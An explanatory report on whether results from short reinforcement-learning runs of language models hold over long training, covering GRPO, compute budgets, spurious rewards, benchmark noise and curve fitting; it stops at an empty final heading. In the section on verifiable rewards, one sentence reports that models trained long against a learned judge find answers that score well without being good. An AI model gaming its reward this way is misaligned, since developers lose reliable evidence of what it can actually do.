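# Do findings from short reinforcement-learning runs of language models hold over long training?

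## Short runs, long runs and what convergence means

In reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, developers have a pretrained large language model attempt problems, score the attempts, and adjust the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. Large-scale RL has been central to how companies build their strongest models since early 2025, when DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. Long runs go through thousands of weight updates and can take weeks on hundreds of GPUs, but most published experiments stop after a few hundred updates, often after a few days on a single machine with eight GPUs.

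Researchers use short runs to decide which algorithm to use in long ones, and to predict how high the scores will climb and whether the model will pick up new skills or unwanted habits. The evidence on whether short runs are a good guide is recent, because few groups published detailed accounts of long runs before 2025.

### From sampled answers to a weight update

In each cycle of training, the system draws a batch of problems, the model writes several answers to each, and a program checks every answer and assigns it a reward. Each answer is called a rollout, and the number of rollouts per problem is the group size. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its base model by RL alone. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer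 in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the model's code was checked against a set of test cases.

Rewards that a program can compute in this way are called verifiable rewards, and they make long runs practical. Where no reliable check existed, Guo and colleagues limited RL to hundreds of steps, because a model trained for long against a learned judge tends to find answers that score well without being good.

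The next task is to turn rewards into a direction for the update. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same problem. The advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

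If two of a problem's eight rollouts are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers it for those in the six wrong ones, within a clipping limit that keeps one batch from moving the model too far. Only relative differences within the group matter, so the rewards of +1 and −1 used in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) give the same two advantages.

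If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. This is common. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight right in about 66% of groups, and a model that solves it 1% of the time gets all eight wrong in about 92%. The training signal therefore comes mostly from problems of medium difficulty, and the set of such problems changes as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any problem that the model has solved at least 90% of the time. A data set that is informative at step 200 may have few useful problems left by step 5,000.

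Dividing by the standard deviation also gives larger advantages to groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each correct rollout when two in eight are correct. Some researchers leave the division out, but then hard problems that the model solves only occasionally have less influence on training.

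### Pass rates, entropy and the KL penalty

The usual score for a run is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At k = 8, the first model still scores 0.5, while the second scores 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 0.996. A rise in pass@1 can therefore come from more reliable answers to problems the model could already solve some of the time. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes RL similarly, saying that if the right answer is among the base model's 15 most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one. Researchers disagree about whether long training does more than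 this.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural units), and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. When entropy is low, the eight rollouts for a problem look much alike, so more groups end up all correct or all wrong. Khatri and colleagues saw entropy fall in all their experiments, but it predicted performance poorly. Two runs with different batch sizes had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the larger-batch run did much better on outside tests throughout.

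The original form of GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference policy. The training objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the copy. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the multiple to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that the model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that refreshing the reference policy balances room to explore against stability. A 300-step experiment with the same settings would end before the first replacement, so it could not show the effect of refreshing the reference policy.

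Many later projects removed the penalty. In *Q&A 3*, a set of course slides, Lambert lists DAPO, Mistral's Magistral and GLM-5 among them, and agrees with the usual explanation that a verifiable reward leaves less room for over-optimisation than a learned one.

### The gap in compute

Eight GPUs running for three days use 576 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 on one study. They first compared design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then tested their combined recipe, ScaleRL, in runs of 16,000, with the largest run reaching 100,000. On a single eight-GPU machine, 16,000 GPU-hours would take 83 days and 100,000 would take about 17 months.

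DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, according to its supplement. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, an open 32-billion-parameter model, the American institute Ai2 resumed the RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, VentureBeat reported. The extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the R1-Zero run.

| Run | Model size (parameters) | GPU-hours | Steps | Rollouts per step |
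|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs for three days | usually a few billion | 576 | often a few hundred | varies |
| Khatri and colleagues, first comparisons | 8 billion | 3,500–4,000 | – | 768 |
| Khatri and colleagues, tests of the full recipe | 8 billion | 16,000 | – | 768 |
| ProRL (Nvidia, 2025), as Khatri and colleagues describe it | 1.5 billion | 16,000 | about 2,000 | – |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout | 17 billion × 16 experts | 50,000 | 7,100 | – |
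| Khatri and colleagues, largest run | 8 billion | 100,000 | 7,400 | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (Guo and colleagues) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 101,000 | 10,400 | 512 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, extension only (VentureBeat) | 32 billion | about 113,000 | – | – |

In this report, a short run lasts up to a few hundred steps or about 1,000 GPU-hours, and a long run lasts thousands of steps and usually uses 10,000 GPU-hours or more.

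GPU-hours alone are a crude measure of how long a run is. R1-Zero and the largest ScaleRL run used nearly the same number, but on different chips and with models of very different size. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total, and went through its training problems 1.6 times. The ScaleRL run trained for 7,400 steps of 2,048 answers each, or about 15 million in total. It had some 52,000 problems and generated 16 answers each time a problem came up, so each problem came up about 18 times on average. ScaleRL's training therefore consisted mostly of repeated problems, while most of R1-Zero's were new, and this difference matters for any claim about what extra training adds.

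Step counts alone are no better as a measure of a run's length. In R1-Zero's training, a step was one weight update, and each round of sampling supplied 16 of them. Counting rounds instead would give 650 steps, a sixteenth as many, for the same run. A full pass over the data took about 1,000 steps in most of the early comparisons by Khatri and colleagues and about 6,500 in R1-Zero. Batch sizes can also mislead. Khatri and colleagues at one point call the 2,048 in their largest run "prompts", though elsewhere they count batch sizes in answers. If the figure did mean prompts, the run would have produced 16 times as many answers. A usable report gives steps, rollouts per step and passes over the data as well as GPU-hours.

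A typical short run also ends early in training. In Khatri and colleagues' set-up, the first pass over the data takes about 1,500 GPU-hours. They exclude this period when fitting their curves, because early training is noisy and sometimes flattens too soon. An experiment of 576 GPU-hours would fall entirely within the excluded period.

### Why most academic runs are short

The most obvious reason is cost. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the three-day experiment costs about $1,150 and a run like R1-Zero's about $202,000. RL results also vary between repeats, so a fair comparison of two methods needs several runs of each. With three runs per method at 100,000 GPU-hours per run, the comparison would cost $1.2 million.

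Lambert (2026) argued in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk at Cornell University, that complete post-training at the frontier is fast becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining was in early 2023. The talk included an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL rose from 5% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

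Lambert also argued that large-scale RL uses far more compute than small runs would suggest. Long rollouts take up a lot of memory, and tasks without an automatic check need other language models as graders. Monitoring uses compute too, and OpenAI put its overhead at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Tasks have also become slow. In a day of production training at Microsoft AI, the median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science and 93 minutes for software engineering. A system that finished each batch before updating the weights would make fewer than 50 updates on software-engineering tasks in three days. Real systems generate rollouts and update the weights at the same time, but an academic group studying such tasks still gets far fewer steps for its money than it would from mathematics problems.

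*How to scale RL* (2025), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, named the lack of stable training software as a second obstacle, and expected it to ease sooner than the shortage of compute. The baseline method of Khatri and colleagues became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, so more compute would not have extended its useful run. The problem of method was still open a year later, when Lambert (2026) counted scaling laws for RL among the field's "vastly underexplored" questions in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*.

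### Three meanings of convergence

Authors often justify stopping a run by saying that it had converged, which usually means that the curve looks flat. RL curves tend to rise fast and then slowly, and Interconnects describes runs in which about 80% of the gain in accuracy comes in the first few steps. After a rise like that, slow progress is hard to see. If accuracy climbs steadily by ten points between 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours, a 576-GPU-hour stretch adds about 0.6 points. That is less than the 3.3 points a single problem is worth on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition that many papers use as a test.

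A plateau can also depend on the training settings or on what is measured. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped. Any level the curve had been approaching before then applied only under the shorter limit. Ai2 had already released Olmo 3 Think as finished when it trained the model for three more weeks and gained more than five points on AIME. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* describes training the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version for one more pass over the data, about 1,850 steps, with the same recipe. Reasoning stayed the same but instruction following and safety improved, so whether that run had converged depends on which score is used.

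A stricter meaning of convergence is that the run has come close to a fitted ceiling. The researcher fits a curve to the scores so far and finds the value A that the curve approaches as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve. The ceiling is a prediction, and more training can prove it wrong. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours matched the scores over the next 50,000. From three repeated runs, they estimate an error of about ±0.02 in A, so a difference of 0.01 between two ceilings means little. The ceiling holds only for a given model, data set and method. When they raised the length budget from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, A rose from 0.610 to 0.645.

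"Converged" can also suggest that the model has reached the best attainable reward, the highest score that any setting of its weights could produce on those problems. No training curve measures this. A fitted ceiling, if correct, shows only that the best attainable reward is at least that high. For example, one version of Khatri and colleagues' method had a fitted ceiling of 0.52. When they changed the numerical precision of the model's last layer, the ceiling rose to 0.61 with the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same problems. If the second fit is sound, the best attainable reward is at least 0.09 above the first ceiling.

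### Four meanings of carrying over

Suppose a group trains a small model on mathematics for 300 steps, once with method X and once with method Y, and X finishes four points ahead. The claim that this result holds over long training could mean any of the following.

- The run with X, if it continues, keeps to the course that its first 300 steps suggest.
- X is still ahead of Y after 10,000 steps. This can fail even when both runs go exactly as predicted, because a curve that starts more slowly may have the higher ceiling.
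- X also beats Y on a much larger model.
- The gain from X shows up on other tasks, such as programming, or on mathematics problems from a different source.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the rest. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches kept improving on a held-out validation set, made up of problems from the same source as the training data but not used in training. The same runs stagnated early on downstream benchmarks, which use problems from other sources. Small batches also looked better than large ones at low compute but fell behind later. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted that the small-batch runs would keep improving on the validation set and still have chosen the wrong batch size for a long run.

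## What the gains of the first few hundred steps consist of

A model can gain more than 20 points on a mathematics test within 300 steps of RL. Whether a longer run would add to that gain depends on what it consists of. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, warn that a higher score can reflect a higher ceiling, better efficiency or only a change in what the test measures. An early gain can have four components:

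- The grader can read more of the answers. A model that solves 30% of the problems but uses the required answer format only a fifth of the time scores about 6%. If it learns the format and nothing else, it scores 30%.
- The model makes more use of abilities it already had, for example by settling on a method that it previously used only some of the time.
- The model acquires new skill, including the skill to carry out correctly steps that it used to get wrong.
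- The measurement is off. Chance moves scores on small tests, and a poorly run test of the untrained model makes later scores look like progress.

The score stops rising from better formatting once nearly every answer has the right format, and from a switch to a better method once the model always uses that method. Both can happen within a short run, and then the early part of the score curve poorly predicts the rest.

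### Formatting and the first 50 steps

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gain inside a model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with GRPO for 600 steps. They saved a copy every 50 steps, for a total of 13 including the starting model. An answer earned a reward only if it was numerically correct and appeared inside an answer tag or a box.

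At each layer, this model represents text as lists of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature stands for from the text on which it is most active. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 924 in one has nothing to do with feature 924 in another. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on data from all 13 copies, with 12,288 features of which 32 are active at a time. They froze it and used it to describe every copy, in a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. The drift of a feature f is then the change in its average activation between the first and last copies:

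$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(600) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

Only about ten features changed much. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the model's output. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The falling learning rate explains little of this early concentration. If the rate followed a cosine curve over the full 600 steps, the first 50 account for only about a sixth of the summed learning rate.

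Du and colleagues graded every answer in two ways to separate formatting from mathematics. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the rewarded format. Lenient accuracy counts a correct answer in any format, using the last number when there is no box or tag. They also recorded the tag rate, the share of answers in a valid format whether correct or not. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate.

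| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| After the short run | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| Untrained, with amplified features added | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, while lenient accuracy rose by three points. If lenient accuracy had stayed at 0.275, the higher tag rate would still have produced about 87% of the gain the product formula predicts. The same pattern appeared on other tests. A run trained on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, gained 23 points of strict accuracy there but only 5 of lenient accuracy. On MATH-500, which contains 500 competition-style problems, it gained 13 points of strict accuracy and 3 of lenient accuracy.

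The last row of the table comes from an experiment called steering, which involves no training. Du and colleagues took the untrained model and added the directions of the strengthened features to its layer-27 activations as it wrote:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f$$

Here x is the original activation, S is the set of strengthened features, d_f is the direction of feature f and α is the steering strength. At α = 10 the model scored about as well as the trained one, while adding random directions produced no similar peak. At α = 20 the model broke down and strict accuracy fell to zero. Du and colleagues say steering recovers around 80% of the gain from RL, although in this comparison the steered model scored slightly higher than the trained one.

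Formatting matters so much here partly because the reward required boxed answers, and the untrained model boxed only 9% of its answers. A model that already boxed nearly all its answers would gain little from learning the format.

### Two thousand more steps

The short run appeared to reach a plateau. Du and colleagues attribute this to the learning-rate schedule, which kept shrinking the updates. They restarted from the plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, strict accuracy also reached 0.408, and the tag rate reached 0.983.

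The starting figure of 0.300 appears to belong to the untrained model, since the strict accuracy and tag rate listed with it are only 0.050 and 0.108. If so, the rise covers both the short run and the continuation. If formatting is counted first, it accounts for about 71% of the total gain in strict accuracy, and better mathematics accounts for the other 29%, up from 13% after the short run alone. This fits the view that formatting improves first and mathematical skill builds up more slowly.

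But the evidence for the extra skill is thin. The published scores are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, on which 0.300 and 0.408 would be 36 and 49 correct answers. If the model had not improved, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve, treating the two sets of answers as independent. Formatting can also still affect lenient scores, because the grader reads the wrong number if a model reaches the right answer and then writes another number without using a box. Steering alone raised lenient accuracy by almost six points, through some mixture of chance, clearer answers and better reasoning.

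Another experiment suggests that the trained model differs from the untrained one in more than formatting. Du and colleagues identified a set of features linked to arithmetic and switched them off in the trained model. Its lenient accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Putting the arithmetic features into the untrained model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through RL. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the untrained one. This steadier activity could count as a new skill or as better use of an existing one.

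Du and colleagues also tested whether the model could already solve some problems before RL that it seemed to have learned to solve through training. They took 29 GSM8K problems that a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled 64 answers to each from the pre-RL model. It solved every problem at least once, and on average 23.5% of its answers were correct. RL had therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. But these problems are easy, and researchers disagree about whether longer training enables a model to solve harder ones that the base model cannot.

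These experiments cover only mathematics and one family of models. In the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the features that grew most also respond to formatting, but the experiments that switch features off were inconclusive for these two models.

### Random and wrong rewards

If early training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with increasingly uninformative rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

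| Reward | What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A majority answer marked as wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

All five rewards produced most of their effect early, generally within 50 steps, though the random reward worked more slowly. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the incorrect-label reward. Meta's Llama 3 models and Ai2's OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness or opposed to it.

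Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code as part of its solution and predicts the output without running the code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It was right in 60.9% of those answers, compared with 28% of the others. Code reasoning rose to around 90% of answers within 15 steps with every reward except the random one. With the random reward, it rose more gradually, to as much as 95.6%.

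Starting the untrained model's answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points, because that model does worse with code than without. Switching away from code accounted for 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's average gain from RL. In both models, then, early training moved answers towards the method that already worked better.

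With ground-truth rewards, code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B also jumped at first, but then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This suggests that a second source of improvement takes over after the initial switch to code. A run that stopped at step 15 would not have shown this second source.

### Why a coin flip could help

An inaccurate reward can still carry information. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards and describe a simple measure of how much signal is left:

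$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Here ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward, and ρ⁻ is the chance that a correct answer doesn't earn one. If the rewards are reversed on 40% of questions, J is 0.2, and the model should still improve, but more slowly. In one such experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. If a coin flip decides the reward, both error rates are 0.5 and J is zero. The theory then predicts drift in no consistent direction, so a consistent gain needs another explanation.

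Shao and colleagues proposed that the clipping limit in GRPO explains the gains from random rewards. The limit caps how much an update can raise a token's probability relative to its previous value. With a cap of 20%, a token at 0.50 can rise to 0.60, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but the cap lets the model's usual choices gain more probability, and for Qwen2.5-Math those choices include code reasoning. When they removed clipping, 650 steps of random rewards no longer produced the same improvement. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed used for sampling.

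Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They derive a bound on the bias that clipping introduces and conclude that this bias gives no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers entropy, but lower entropy alone does not guarantee better answers. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, including distilled versions, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs. This conflicts with the idea that only Qwen-Math models benefit, though a distilled model may have useful behaviors that an ordinary Llama lacks.

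Another explanation is that the model recalls solutions it has memorized. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model did not reproduce the rest of any problem. Its training data evidently included much of MATH-500, and random rewards may have helped it recall the solutions.

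Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They take this as proof that leaked problems explain the earlier result, but the new task also differs from MATH-500 in content, and habits that help with competition problems may not help with long calculations. Shao and colleagues had seen something similar on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, where rewards other than ground truth changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

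*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tests the memory explanation by examining the network's internals, and identifies layers that appear to trigger recall. In these tests, it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. That assumes part of what the experiment was meant to explain, since a model can also start solving a question for other reasons.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the "incorrect" labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the data and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model did no better than one trained with a format reward, and on MATH-500 it scored 9 points below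 one trained on correct labels. This weakens the incorrect-label result but not the coin-flip result, because Zhu and Kang did not repeat that experiment. Their "random annotations" are random numbers used as answer keys, and training on them lowered the model's score below where it started.

No single explanation covers all the results, but all of them can be explained without assuming that random rewards teach the model any mathematics. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that the gains from such rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The lay summary for the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding a spurious-reward run to future experiments as a control. If a new method beats the model as it was before reinforcement learning but does not beat random rewards, the experiment gives little reason to expect the method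 to keep helping over long training.

### Choosing a method and getting better at it

In ordinary models, it is hard to tell whether a skill came from reinforcement learning or was already there, because nobody knows everything the model learned in pretraining. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses a made-up task, arithmetic on 11 numbers with scrambled names, to get around this problem. In some problems the model applies a series of operations to a known number, and in others it finds an unknown starting number from the result.

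Three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were first trained on worked examples with two to five operations. The solutions for one version all worked forward from the start, those for another all worked backward from the end, and those for the third were a random mix of both. Working forward suits the problems with a known start, and working backward suits the others. All three versions solved about 80% of new problems of the same length.

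The models then diverged during RL on problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model that had seen both methods reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem. Most of its gain came from learning which method to use for each kind of problem. A smaller part came from making fewer mistakes after choosing the right method, which is new skill in a modest sense, but no new method appeared in any run.

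Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that the model got better at a method only when the RL problems were harder than the worked examples. Training data that is too easy could therefore make RL seem only to select among methods without improving them. The experiment is also limited by its short runs, which lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, and by its KL penalty, which was 50 times as strong as the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A penalty that strong might discourage new methods, although Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that their results held up when they varied the settings.

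### Baselines that start too low

The size of a gain also depends on how well researchers tested the model before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% for the same model and test, with settings chosen to suit the model. From that baseline, the random reward would have added 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the ground-truth reward 14.2 instead of 29.1.

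Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines reported in seven widely shared RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores. They found that most of the papers had substantially understated the starting score. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under better test conditions. But they compared published figures and did not retest the trained models. Better settings might raise their scores too, so subtracting a new baseline from an old final score gives only a rough correction.

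Experiments that change the prompt within one study avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher without the chat template, the standard markup placed around a question. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model up to that level. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with the random reward did.

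A few worked examples in the prompt can have the same effect. In a comparison by Du and colleagues, examples raised a model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8% without RL, while RL without examples raised it to 76.0%. On MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Prompting matched almost all of the gain from RL on the easier test and about a third of it on the harder one. The rest of the gain on MATH-500 could be new skill, or an existing ability that these examples did not bring out.

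### Chance on a 30-question test

Even with good settings, a short test gives noisy results. If a model answers each of n questions once and has a chance p of getting each right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 30 questions and p = 0.3, the standard error is 0.084, or about 8 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models' scores is about 12 points. About 670 questions would reduce it to 2.5 points, enough to distinguish a 5-point gain from chance. On MATH-500, the standard error of a 30% score is about 2 points, so chance does not explain the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

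Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs per model on tests of this size, and used ten for AIME when they re-evaluated published models. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

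| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 (RL) | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B (RL) | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Of the RL models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. Its lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is about three times the standard error for ten runs of each model.

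RL did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not already learned from a reasoning model's answers. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME 2024, but nothing on AIME 2025. Leaked problems may account for part of this difference. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the text of 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. AIME 2025 was also harder for the model, so smaller gains there would not be surprising even without leaks.

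Testing on repeated runs has since become a research subject of its own. *ReasonBENCH*, presented at a 2026 conference, provides tools for running reasoning methods many times and reporting confidence intervals for quality and cost. It covers six tests and compares ten ways of using a model, but it does not follow models through RL training.

Repeated testing reduces the noise from sampling answers, but the 30 questions stay the same, so a model that happens to suit the AIME 2024 problems will score well in all ten tests. Repeated testing also can't replace repeated training runs, because final scores and fitted ceilings both vary from one training run to another.

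## Fitting the training curve and predicting where it ends

To forecast a long run, researchers usually train for a while, fit a formula for the training curve to the scores so far, and see where the fitted curve levels off. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula, because two curves that match the same early scores can end at very different scores.

### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues describe the score R as a function of compute C, measured in GPU-hours:

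$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the score before training and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, since the denominator then equals 2. B sets how steeply the curve rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, but nine times as much if B is 2. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with a slow start, a steep middle and a long flat end.

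The fitted values for the standard setup, an 8-billion-parameter model with 768 answers per step, were C_mid = 2,542, B = 1.92 and A = 0.610. By this formula, the model makes half its gain in 2,542 GPU-hours, 90% in 8,000 and 97% in 16,000.

Once C is much larger than C_mid, the term (C_mid/C)^B is small. Because 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x, the formula becomes

$$R(C) \approx A - \frac{D}{C^B}, \qquad D = (A - R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^B$$

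This is a power law, the kind of formula researchers normally use for pretraining. Each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by 2^B, or about 3.8 in the standard setup. The two formulas agree almost exactly at 16,000 GPU-hours, but at 1,500 the power law gives a score far below where the model started, and that score falls without limit as C approaches zero.

### The fitting procedure

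Khatri and colleagues fit the curve as follows:

1. They set aside 1,000 randomly chosen problems from Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 math problems, and train on the rest.
2. Every 100 steps, the model writes 16 answers to each of the 1,000 problems. The share of correct answers among these 16,000 is one point on the curve.
3. They drop the points from roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.
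4. They try 71 values of A, from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of these 7,100 pairs, they find the B that brings the curve closest to the points.
5. They keep the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The fit uses a grid because fitting all three numbers at once proved difficult. The grid also caps the fitted sigmoid's ceiling at 0.8.

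With 16,000 answers per point, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.4 percentage points, but results differ by more than that between runs. The error margin of 0.02 on the ceiling A comes from three repeated runs of the standard setup, in which A varied by up to 0.015 in either direction. Three runs are few for estimating a margin, and all three used the same batch size and answer length, so the margin could be different with other settings.

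A 300-step run measured on this schedule would give three points for fitting a formula with three unknowns, so the curve could pass through or close to them even if the formula were wrong. More frequent measurements would add points, but all from the same early part of training.

Curve fitting has a narrower purpose in RL than in pretraining. According to Interconnects, pretraining laws help a developer configure a run that is too large to try out first, while RL laws mostly help them decide which algorithm to run for much longer on a given model. Accuracy on a set of RL problems is also much more bounded than the next-token prediction error that pretraining laws describe.

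### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

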